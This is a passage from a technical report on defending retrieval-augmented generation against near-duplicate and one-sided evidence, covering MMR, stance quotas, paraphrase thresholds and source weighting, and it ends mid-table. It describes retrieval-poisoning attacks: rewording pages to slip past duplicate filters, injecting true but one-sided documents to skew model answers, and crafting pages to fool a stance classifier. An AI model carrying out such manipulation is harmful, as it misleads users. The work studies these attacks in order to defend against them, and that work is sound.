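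The similarity threshold matters more than the choice of software. In a small test on two pairs of topics, fully paraphrased passages had an average similarity of 0.888 to the original, so a threshold of 0.8 would catch them but 0.95 would not. Passages with 80% paraphrased and 20% unrelated sentences averaged 0.796, so even the 0.8 threshold would narrowly miss them.

A manipulator can exploit this by rewriting a page until its similarity falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes that harder but also deletes more independent pages on the same subject. Broder and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness in their system, which always sampled word sequences the same way. The previous section covers which detectors miss rewritten copies, and the attack tests later in the report, including those of the GuardRAG defence, cover deliberate evasion.

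### Choosing pages that differ

Diversification leaves the collection alone and changes which pages the system picks for each question. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced the best-known method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks the most relevant page first, then repeatedly adds the page with the highest score:

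score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any page already chosen

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the method ranks by relevance alone. Picking 5 pages from a pool of 100 takes fewer than 400 comparisons between stored embeddings, so each question needs very little computation.

Suppose the system has already chosen page A, the UC Irvine press release about caffeine. The candidates for the second place are a near-copy of A, Perry's failed replication (page B), and an article that argues A's side in new words. With invented similarities, the scores are:

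| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to A | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.7 | Score, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of A | 0.89 | 0.98 | −0.045 | 0.329 | **0.703** |
| Page B | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.405 | 0.635 |
| A's side in new words | 0.78 | 0.35 | **0.215** | **0.441** | 0.667 |

At λ = 0.5, the near-copy scores 0.5 × 0.89 − 0.5 × 0.98 = −0.045, well below page B's 0.175. But the reworded article scores 0.215, so the top two results still support the same side. MMR favors text that differs from the results already selected, regardless of what it argues. Perry's paper may look more like the press release than the reworded article does, because it describes the same experiment. Stance balancing addresses this problem directly, as the next section explains.

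At λ = 0.9, MMR selects the near-copy. A designer who wants MMR to remove copies must therefore give diversity considerable weight, which worsens the results when there are no copies to remove.

### Why studies of diversification disagreed

LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, include MMR as an option that is off by default. Research has given designers little guidance on when to turn it on. Vendi-RAG and DF-RAG, which diversify their results, reported gains of several percent, while other controlled comparisons found that MMR made no difference or made answers less relevant.

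Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, attribute the disagreement between studies to how much repetition their candidate pools contained. DF-RAG cut long texts into fixed-length passages and Vendi-RAG searched repeatedly, so both had pools full of repeated material. The studies that found no benefit used pools with little repetition.

To test this explanation, the researchers used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs passages from two different Wikipedia articles. Every selection method chose five passages from the same pool of about 100. Coverage is the share of the needed passages in the pool that reached the top five. These are the results on clean pools, with answers from Qwen3.8-27B:

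| Selection | Coverage | Answers matching the reference exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Five most relevant | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1% | 36.4% |

The more weight MMR gave to diversity, the more it harmed the results. At λ = 0.5, coverage fell by about 20 points and answer accuracy by 9. Brouillette and colleagues suggest that the passages a question needs usually lie close to it in the embedding space, so choosing more varied passages replaces them with related but useless ones. Adding MMR after a reranker also harmed results on clean pools, lowering exact answers on HotpotQA from 41.0% to 38.2% with a smaller generator.

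### The Birthday Honours example

One HotpotQA question needed the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Brouillette and colleagues compared three methods on it. All three put the 1925 article first, so they differed only in how they filled the other four places:

| Method | Articles in the other four places | Found "George V"? |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | The honours lists for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927 | No |
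| RNG-Score | The 1915 list, David Lloyd George, the emperor Henry V and George V | Yes, in fifth place |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | Edward VII and three less relevant articles, including one on a Marquess of Bath | No |

Ranking by relevance filled the list with nearly identical articles about other years. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) avoided them but diversified the results too much and also missed George V.

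The RNG-Score, which Brouillette and colleagues introduce, penalises a page only when a more relevant page is close to it. In their formula, *d* is a distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), the sum covers every page *v* that is closer to the question than page *w*, and negative terms count as zero:

score(w) = d(question, w) + Σ [d(question, w) − d(v, w) + γ]

The method selects the pages with the lowest scores, and γ sets how strict the penalty is. In the caffeine example with γ = 0, the near-copy of A is 0.11 from the question and 0.02 from A, so it scores 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.20. It still ranks ahead of page B, which has no penalty and scores 0.25. A second near-copy, 0.12 from the question and 0.02 from each of the others, gets two penalties and scores 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.32. The method can therefore accept one near-copy while excluding a larger group of them. It does not penalise pages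 with identical embeddings for resembling each other, so exact hashing should run first.

### When diversification starts to help

Brouillette and colleagues then added near-duplicates to the pools by copying passages and shuffling their sentences. They made the test deliberately harsh by taking half of the copies from passages needed to answer the question, much as a manipulator might copy the most relevant page. They kept the pool size fixed and measured redundancy as the share of passage pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

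The table compares coverage when the system always takes the most relevant passages, always uses MMR with λ = 0.7, or follows a rule that switches between the two:

| Near-duplicate pairs in the pool | Always most relevant | Always MMR | Rule | Questions on which the rule used MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.12% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.30% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 81.0% |
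| 0.54% | 62.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.8% |
| 1.2% | 54.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| 14.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 92.9% |

Diversification began to help when between 0.12% and 0.30% of passage pairs were near-duplicates, which is very little repetition. A pool of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, so four near-identical passages (6 pairs) would reach the low end of that range, and six (15 pairs) would reach the high end.

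Overlapping passages had a similar but usually smaller effect. The researchers split text into 60-word passages and increased the overlap from none to 75%. On HotpotQA, coverage fell from 78.1% to 75.0% for the most relevant passages and from 77.6% to 76.6% for MMR with a tuned weight. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four passages, coverage rose from 76.3% to 85.0% with MMR but fell from 74.1% to 73.2% without it. These figures somewhat overstate every method's coverage, because any piece of a needed passage counted, even if it left out the answer.

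The benefit of diversification depended on how many pieces of evidence a question needed. On SciFact, where 92% of questions have one relevant document, neither tuned MMR nor the RNG-Score differed significantly from ranking by relevance at any level of injected copies. If one passage is enough, its copies can fill the other places in the results without pushing out anything the question needs. On FiQA, a set of financial questions that typically have two or three relevant documents, diversification raised coverage by up to 11.3 points.

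### A rule for when to diversify

Under the rule in the table, the system first picks the k most relevant passages and uses the Vendi score to estimate how many distinct documents they amount to. The score is 1 if all the embeddings are the same and k if they are all unrelated. If the score is lower than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs, the system picks again with MMR. The check takes about 20 microseconds per question and uses embeddings the system already has.

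For the caffeine top-k with Perry's paper and four articles about the Borota experiment, the score would be 1.65 if the four articles had identical embeddings and Perry's paper was unrelated to them. That score would trigger diversification for a question that needs two pieces of evidence. If the four articles were instead rewordings with a similarity of 0.89 to one another, the score would rise to 2.23 and the rule would leave them in place. Brouillette and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so a manipulator may well be able to get around the rule by rewording.

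The improvement carried over to written answers. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers from Qwen3.8-27B on two sets of questions, with clean pools and with the most copies:

| Selection | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, most copies | 2WikiMultiHopQA, clean | 2WikiMultiHopQA, most copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | 50.8% | 41.7% | 63.4% | 49.5% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 47.6% | 47.8% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
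| Rule | 50.8% | 47.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |

The rule also worked without retuning in most of 15 further series of retrieval tests, which used other embeddings, other questions and overlapping passages. On clean or nearly clean pools, it lowered coverage by no more than one point, except on FiQA, where the loss was about one point, and on a set of COVID-19 questions with hundreds of relevant documents each, where the loss reached two points.

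In these tests, the researchers took the number of needed pieces from the datasets' labels, which a working system doesn't have. A designer would have to set the number for each type of question or have a model estimate it. The caffeine question looks as if one document could answer it, but the rule never diversifies results when the number is one. A designer should therefore set it to at least two for contested questions, and to three if the answer should draw on Borota, Perry, and Aust and Stahl.

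These results don't show that MMR will find the other side of a dispute. In ArguAna, another dataset in the study, the system receives an argument and must retrieve the best counter-argument. Ranking by relevance scored 38.3 out of 100, and MMR with λ = 0.5 scored 0.2. A good counter-argument covers the same points as the argument it answers, so their embeddings are very close and MMR ranks the counter-argument lower.

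### Corroboration and corrections that look like copies

A study that independently confirms another can also look redundant. Suppose the system has already chosen Perry's paper, and the paper by Aust and Stahl has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity to Perry's of 0.85. With λ = 0.5, MMR gives the second paper a score of −0.025 and ranks it below almost any other candidate. The system then leaves out a second experiment that found no effect, which is evidence the reader needs.

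Corrections are even easier to lose. If a newspaper adds a 20-word correction to the end of a 600-word article, the old and new versions share 596 of 616 five-word sequences, an overlap of 97%. MinHash would almost certainly treat them as duplicates, and a system that kept the older version would lose the correction.

Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *GVD*, tested how well software can tell whether two rules are duplicates, a contradiction, a refinement or none of these. They used 500 pairs of rules from companies' guidelines, which annotators had already labelled. Cosine similarity alone scored 0.56 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Adding a model that checks whether each rule implies or contradicts the other raised the score to 0.90. Also checking the words that differ, such as numbers and negations, raised it to 0.94.

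The system drops duplicates automatically but sends contradictions, refinements and changed values to a person for review. Contradictions and refinements made up about 9% of 4,396 decisions, so the review is manageable for a company's own documents. Review would be much harder on the open web, where the text isn't already in short rules that people have approved.

Keeping every version creates a different problem, since the system may retrieve the wrong ones. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked a standard RAG system how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform. The system retrieved near-identical pages for three versions, including one that listed the function as deprecated, and the model gave the wrong answer. Recording each passage's version and filtering by it raised accuracy on version-specific questions from 55% to 100%, though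 the test had only 20 of them.

### Which copy to keep

Removing duplicates means choosing which copy to keep. Many filters process documents in sequence and keep whichever copy arrives first, so the choice depends on the crawler's schedule. Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* warns website owners that AI systems often group near-duplicate pages and pick one to represent them, and that the chosen page may be outdated. It adds that republished articles make the original source harder to identify.

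Each simple policy has a weakness:

| Copy to keep | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First one indexed | Needs no extra work | Drops later corrections |
| Earliest date | Often closest to the origin | May be out of date, and publishers can backdate pages |
| Latest date | More likely to include corrections | A manipulator can republish an altered copy |
| Most relevant to the question | Fits the question best | Favours pages written to rank highly |
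| The page that copies name as the original | Credits the original publisher | Depends on the copiers being honest |

The last policy uses canonical tags, which Bing recommends. These links in a page's code point to the preferred version. A page without a tag may or may not be a copy, but a tag that points to another publisher's page is fairly good evidence of copying, since a manipulator gains little by crediting another publisher.

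A reasonable default is to keep the latest version from the earliest publisher and store the other URLs with it. For the Borota coverage, the system would keep the current version of the university's release, with any correction, and a record of which outlets reprinted it. It could then still show that many outlets carried the story without giving each one a place in the top-k results.

Broder and colleagues point out that each version of a paper may closely resemble the one before it while version 100 looks nothing like version 1. Their method links every pair of documents above the similarity threshold and groups all connected documents into one cluster, so a single representative could stand for documents that say quite different things. Comparing each document directly with the representative would catch these differences.

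It is safest to keep all the copies in the index, label each with its group, and choose among them when someone asks a question. This takes more storage than deleting copies, and the retriever must return a larger pool so that one group can't fill it. But staff can correct a bad grouping without crawling the pages again, and the system can still retrieve an older version when someone asks about it.

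## Trials of balancing the stances in the evidence

MMR doesn't account for a document's stance, so it can still fill the top-k with one side of a dispute. Stance balancing reserves places in the top-k for each side. Yang and colleagues ran the main trial of this method, testing it against documents that are true but one-sided.

### An attack that uses only true statements

The trial used 210 questions, five on each of 42 topics from a public list of controversial issues, such as standardised testing and over-the-counter birth control. The collection held about 52,000 documents, and each topic had roughly 35 short human-written texts arguing for or against. Yang and colleagues used a language model to write more documents from real source passages, then added two, four, five or seven per topic, all on the same side. No two of the added documents had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so a duplicate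 filter set at that threshold would have removed none of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question from the top five documents. GPT-5-mini then judged the stance of each answer, which gave these average scores on the scale from −1 (all opposing) to +1 (all supporting):

| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
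|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

Before the attack, the score was +0.043. If no answers were neutral, a score of +0.373 would mean that about 69% of answers supported the proposition and 31% opposed it.

The added documents ranked well. At the highest level, they made up 18.9% of a topic's documents, but supporting ones took an average of 1.7 of the five places in the generator's input and opposing ones took 1.4. On average, fewer than two added documents among the five were therefore enough to shift the answers.

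The prompt may have made the attack easier. It required the model to answer only from the documents, in three to five sentences, and prohibited it from refusing or calling the evidence insufficient. If the model had been allowed to note that its evidence looked one-sided, its answers might have shifted less.

### The classifier, the quota and the instruction

The defence sits between the retriever and the generator and changes neither. It has three steps:

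1. A small classifier labels the stance of the 20 highest-ranked documents.
2. The system picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a stance is short, it searches down to rank 50. If it still can't fill a place, it takes the next document by rank, whatever its stance.
3. An added instruction warns the generator that one position may be over-represented. It asks the generator to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and to reflect the disagreement if the question is genuinely contested.

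Yang and colleagues took a 355-million-parameter model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and trained it further on 1,898 labelled documents. On topics not in the training data, its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three labels) was 0.889. F1 was 0.973 for neutral documents and about 0.85 for supporting and opposing ones. Most errors confused support with opposition, which is the worst kind for a quota.

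At the two highest levels of injection, the researchers also tested the quota and the instruction separately:

| Documents added | Share | No defence | Instruction only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

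The quota alone brought the score closer to zero by 0.186 to 0.287. The instruction alone brought it closer by only 0.019 to 0.130, because it can't supply documents that the retriever left out. Together they left a skew of only 0.005 to 0.034. Across all four levels of injection, the full defence reduced the skew by 0.106 to 0.350, although at the lowest level the reduction was too small to rule out chance.

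When the attacker injected supporting documents, the quota reduced the average number reaching the generator only from 1.7 to 1.2. The quota normally reserves two places for the supporting side, so the attacker probably still supplied more than half of that side's case. Balancing limits how much room a side gets, but a manipulator can still influence which arguments represent it.

### Other generators, delay and answer quality

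Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the 18.9% level with four other generators, without adjusting the defence to any of them:

| Generator | Supporting documents added: before / after defence | Opposing documents added: before / after defence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 / +0.063 | −0.424 / −0.034 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 / +0.045 | −0.095 / +0.019 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 / +0.053 | −0.353 / −0.005 |
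| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 / +0.058 | −0.314 / +0.043 |

The defence reduced the skew in all eight cases. The reduction was statistically unclear only for Gemma with opposing documents, which had barely moved that model even without the defence. After the supporting attack, all four models still leaned slightly towards the supporting side, and the researchers have not established why.

Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude Opus 4.8 needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took just under a second, or 16%. When the system labelled all 50 documents, these times rose to about 0.3 and 3.8 seconds. The defence makes no extra calls to the generator, but a designer needs labelled documents to train the classifier.

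When the system was not under attack, the defence seemed to improve its answers. GPT-5.4 compared 210 pairs of answers without knowing which came from the defended system. On a five-point scale, coverage of the relevant arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 and relevance from 4.72 to 4.88, while accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed. Two people who rated 50 of the pairs also gave the defended answers slightly higher average marks on all four measures, though they agreed on which answer was better only 60% of the time.

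### Fewer injected documents but more skew

The trial also compared the quota, without the added instruction, with other ways of choosing five documents. These are the results at the 18.9% level:

| Selection | Injected documents among the five (supporting / opposing attack) | Score, supporting attack | Score, opposing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.74 / 1.42 | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random five of the top 20 | 1.27 / 1.15 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
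| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 1.05 / 0.90 | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | 1.18 / 0.99 | +0.153 | +0.038 |

MMR let in the fewest injected documents, but under the opposing attack it left far more skew than the quota did. Under the supporting attack, the two methods did not differ clearly. MMR can replace an injected document with a genuine one that supports the same side in different words, which lowers the injected count without changing the balance. A designer who tests defences by counting the attacker's documents could therefore choose the wrong defence.

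The comparison slightly favours the quota because it could search down to rank 50, while MMR had only the top 20. MMR removed about half the skew in each direction without a classifier, so it is a reasonable substitute when a designer has no labelled documents.

### When the labels are wrong

In the two attacks, 30% and 23% of questions had at least one mislabelled document in the final five. For a question about whether people prefer digital voting methods, two injected documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting, using words such as "disaster". The classifier detected the negative tone but not what it was aimed at, so it labelled both as opposing. The generator then received four supporting documents, one neutral one and no opposing ones. All four supporting documents came from the attacker, one more than without the defence.

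A manipulator could write pages like this on purpose. For example, an article that condemns energy drinks at length and ends by recommending caffeine tablets might take a place meant for a source critical of caffeine. The trial did not include deliberate attempts to fool the classifier.

The quota also depends on finding all three kinds of document. Retrieval failed to find a neutral one in only 10 of 420 cases, but the researchers had added 420 neutral Wikipedia texts to the collection. Retrieval would probably fail more often in collections without such additions.

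### Equal places on a settled question

None of the 210 questions had an accepted answer, and the prompt described each one as contested. The trial therefore can't show what a quota does when the evidence clearly favours one side.

Suppose 18 of 20 candidate documents agree and two dissent. The quota always includes both dissenting documents in the generator's five-document input, which raises dissent from 10% of the pool to 40% of the input. If ranking were unrelated to stance, an ordinary top five would contain neither of them 55% of the time and both only 5% of the time. Because the quota searches down to rank 50, it would include them even if they ranked 49th and 50th.

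Researchers who study the news media use the term "false balance" for coverage that presents science deniers and advocates of a scientific consensus in a balanced manner. Such coverage spreads misinformation in the guise of objectivity, according to *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020). In an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), articles with false balance lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), four agreeing posts persuaded people more than four posts split two against two.

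Readers may also do little to discount a dissenter who lacks expertise. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), people believed a scientific claim only slightly less when an expert in the field disputed it than when someone without that expertise did. A system therefore can't rely on readers to correct an even split, even if it tells them who is dissenting.

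### Evidence from health questions

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, come closest to measuring what equal representation costs on settled questions. They used health questions with known answers, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and varied the mix of helpful and harmful documents. The most damaging documents came from a language model that had received only the question and the wrong answer to argue for. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer on general health questions when the user's wording leaned the right way:

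| Evidence in the input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 92.5% |
| Eight helpful passages, two harmful | 100% |
| One helpful document, one harmful | 39% to 45% |
| Two helpful passages, eight harmful | 4% |

With an even pair, the model did much worse than with no documents. The rows come from different set-ups. The pairs used one document of each kind, while the mixed sets used ten passages with the majority placed first. The rows also show the worst case. On questions about COVID-19, pairs that included another kind of generated misinformation still led to correct answers 68% to 77% of the time, perhaps because developers had trained models harder against false claims about the pandemic.

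These figures suggest that a quota helps when a manipulator has flooded the results and hurts when the results were sound, because it pulls any mix of evidence towards the middle. As a rough illustration, suppose a quota turned every mix in the table into an even pair with 42% correct answers. Accuracy would rise by about 38 percentage points on flooded questions and fall by 58 on sound ones. The quota would therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 60% of result sets were flooded, which few systems are likely to face on settled questions.

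Answers may also be unstable when a model sees one document from each side. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six open-weight models on biomedical questions and found that swapping the order of a correct document and one that contradicted it changed both the models' answers and their confidence. Amirshahi and colleagues found that order had only small effects on GPT-4.1. A designer who uses a quota should still test it with the documents in more than one order.

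Retrieved documents seem to be a bigger source of false balance than the user's tone. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models without retrieval and found that they did not drift towards false balance when users voiced doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution. Evidence from commercial chatbots is harder to interpret. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) describes an audit of 250 health answers from five chatbots in February 2025. The auditors judged 50% of the answers problematic, but although they paid particular attention to false balance, that figure also includes other faults. They had also designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation.

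### Reserved places for the rarer side

A quota can also make manipulation easier. Suppose every genuine page about a product reports that it is safe, and a competitor wants to cast doubt on this. Without a quota, the competitor's pages must reach the top five. With a quota, two pages anywhere in the top 50 are guaranteed 40% of the input, because no other pages dispute the product's safety. Yang and colleagues did not test this case, since their human-written documents were almost evenly divided, with 738 supporting and 740 opposing.

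A designer could reduce the risk by limiting the search to the top 20 and leaving a place empty when no good document exists. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a more flexible alternative. For each claim in an answer, the system returns a set of supporting passages and a set of refuting passages, then decides whether the claim is supported, refuted or too uncertain to judge. Each set should be small enough for a person to check but large enough to include at least one truly relevant passage if the retriever found any. The sets can differ in size, so a side with little evidence doesn't automatically receive equal space.

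The system should group sources by origin before it applies the quota. For the caffeine question, a quota would put Aust and Stahl's replication beside Perry's, which the original top five left out. But two reports of the Borota experiment could take both supporting places and exclude the separate evidence from Sherman and colleagues. If each place went to a different origin, a manipulator would need two apparently independent sources to fill both places on one side.

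### Questions with more than two sides

Many disagreements don't divide into support and opposition. Caffeine might help memory only in the morning, or only in people who rarely drink coffee. A classifier with three labels would mark such findings as supporting, opposing or neutral, and none of these labels records when or for whom caffeine helps. A question about which of four treatments works best has no single proposition to support or oppose.

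*EvidentialRAG* (2026) handles several competing claims. A small language model reads each passage, extracts the claim that answers the question, and assigns evidence to that claim or its rivals. A passage with no useful information adds to the system's measure of ignorance and supports no claim. The system therefore doesn't force the evidence into two camps, but it could presumably count copies of a passage as separate evidence unless it groups them first.

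Another option is to represent views in proportion to how common they are. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* for questions of opinion, such as what sellers think of a new fee. Their system uses a language model to label the opinions in each document before indexing. On seller forums and hotel reviews, this brought the mix of sentiment in the retrieved documents 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. But on the forums, the retrieved documents covered fewer categories of seller by business size.

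Proportional selection relies on the collection being a fair sample of opinion, and a campaign of repeated pages makes the sample unfair. If a company posts 300 reviews of its own hotel, a proportional system will reproduce the distortion. Giving each stance equal space resists this flooding but overrepresents small minorities. Neither rule is safe for every question, so the designer must decide which questions to balance and how.

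### Deciding which questions to balance

The simplest response to false balance is to use quotas only on contested questions. The system must then recognise these questions, and disagreement among the retrieved documents is a poor signal because a manipulator can create it. Two injected pages could make a settled question look contested, which would trigger the quota and reserve places for those pages.

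A list kept outside the collection is harder to manipulate. Yang and colleagues took their topics from such a list, and a company could keep one for the subjects its users ask about. But a list will miss new disputes, and it can't easily separate questions within a topic. For example, whether schools should require a vaccine is a policy question, but whether the vaccine causes a particular illness may have a clear answer. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that even a factual question, such as the price of posting a small parcel, can retrieve forum posts full of opinions.

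Applying the quota to a settled question creates false balance, but leaving it off a contested one can let one side flood the evidence. For health questions, where false balance could lead someone to refuse an effective treatment, a designer might leave the quota off unless a recent review describes the evidence as divided.

### Searching for the claim and its denial

A system with a quota can still choose only among the documents its retriever found. Agrawal and colleagues cite one benchmark in which retrievers favoured supporting documents about 58.5% of the time and another in which retrievers covered every perspective in only 40% of cases. The user's wording can add to the slant, as Leung and Urminsky found with caffeine searches. Similarly, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots which write their own searches often accepted a false premise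 in the question and then looked for material that fitted it. Gemini 3 Pro did so 20% of the time and GPT-5 64%.

Searching for both the claim and its denial addresses this before any documents arrive, and it reserves no places for either side. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, tested it on four sets of claims that fact-checkers or researchers had already judged. A language model wrote a negated version of each claim, the system searched for both versions, and five models gave verdicts from the combined evidence. With Google as the source, average accuracy over the five models changed as follows:

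| Claims | Claim only | Claim and negation |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (biomedical) | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| PubHealth (health) | 48.7% | 50.1% |
| AVeriTeC (social and political) | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| LIAR (political) | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but usually by only a point or two. The method requires a second search and a short model call to write the negation.

Better negations might help more. In one example from the paper, "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" becomes "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine". Both statements can be true, so searching for the second doesn't target evidence against the original claim. In another, a claim that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight becomes a claim that 95% are not, which means the same thing. The system also ranks the combined sentences by their similarity to the original claim,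 which may push opposing evidence back down the ranking.

A designer can check for these faults by asking whether the claim and its negation could both be true. "Caffeine does not improve long-term memory" passes that check for the caffeine question. Even then, the retriever may favour the version of a claim that is closer to its training data. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, made by editing documents to support the negation of a claim while leaving the surrounding text in place.

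### Stating the weight of the evidence

The system can also keep both sides and tell the generator how much evidence supports each. Schmid and colleagues describe a similar approach in journalism, where a broadcaster invites more advocates of the consensus than deniers or warns the audience about false balance beforehand. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, explaining false balance to readers in advance cancelled its effect, and information about the scientific consensus gave the most protection. The same paper cites an earlier study in which misinformation cancelled the benefit of consensus information, so telling the generator how much evidence each side has may sometimes lose its effect when misinformation follows.

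For caffeine, the prompt could state that one experiment found a benefit and two later ones found none. Such a statement must count original sources rather than the documents that repeat them, and account for their quality. McGill University's Office for Science and Society criticises the research tool Consensus for graphs that count papers by their stance, for example on whether essential oils improve memory. The graphs appear to give weak and strong studies the same weight.

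*When Evidence Conflicts* suggests rewriting conflicting documents into a summary that states the disagreement before the model answers, but leaves testing this to future work. The summary would need careful wording, because Metales and colleagues found that a note about reprints could make a model reject true claims. Leaving the judgement entirely to the generator is also risky. In their trial, Yang and colleagues asked for balance only "if the question is genuinely contested", but the model must decide that from documents a manipulator may have supplied.

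### Measuring fairness in single answers

An average stance score near zero can hide slanted answers that cancel out, so a designer also needs to grade each answer individually. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) grades answers to questions about human rights by whether they give an opposing view equal weight, mention it but play it down, or firmly refute it. Giving the opposing view equal weight may be best when a question is contested, but it is false balance when the question is settled.

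*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another test, in which a model answers 1,350 pairs of political questions. Each pair approaches one topic from opposite ideological perspectives. A second model grades the answers separately for even-handedness, refusals and hedging, because a system could otherwise appear neutral by refusing both questions or answering both vaguely. The grader came from the same family as the model that produced the training examples, so it may have favoured familiar phrasing, and the paper treats the results only as indicating the direction of an effect.

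Designers should measure accuracy on settled questions, as Amirshahi and colleagues did. If the correct answer to every test question is "yes", an average stance of zero means the system either answered "no" as often as "yes" or never took a position.

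## Studies of weighting sources and of training models to discount repetition

A stance quota treats all pages on the same side as equally good. To give better sources more influence, a designer can leave the weighting to the generator, supply it with notes about each source, or calculate weights outside the model. A designer can also train the generator to discount repetition.

### Whether models weigh sources without help

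Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of how models answer disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to collect web pages supporting each answer, then showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders. They measured each paragraph's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The five models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced.

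Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs to see what changed their win rates. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the text in a neutral tone, generally made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding one line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, and a manipulator can easily add such a line to any page. However, they gave the models no web addresses and told them to use only the text, so they tested signs of credibility in the writing and not the identity of the publisher.

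When Schuster and colleagues named the publishers, most models favoured institutions over individuals. But a model's rating of a source does not reliably predict how it will treat that source's claims. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model rated one kind of source as more credible when asked directly, but favoured the other kind when their claims conflicted. Wan and colleagues likewise found little relation between models' ratings of paragraphs and the paragraphs' win rates.

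Newer models can nearly always tell which source has the better record, but many don't use this information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues gave models two conflicting reports along with how often each source had been right before. They asked which source had the better record and, separately, which report the model would support. They then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved:

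| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

An explicit rule for weighting evidence can help some models. Adding one to a structured list of the evidence increased the effect of source records by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, but a 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable gain. A designer would therefore have to test any such rule on the model the system uses, and would still need to obtain the source records separately, since web pages don't include them.

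### Adding notes about sources

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested source notes on real claims that fact-checkers had already judged. The researchers searched Google for 3,180 claims and used GPT-4 to find 611 for which the results included both supporting and refuting pages. People confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. The researchers took background on each publisher from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets on factual accuracy and bias.

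They added this background at three stages. They removed pages from publishers with low credibility before ranking, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, or placed a note about the publisher beside each passage in the prompt. The table gives macro-F1, which counts true and false claims equally, on the 287 claims:

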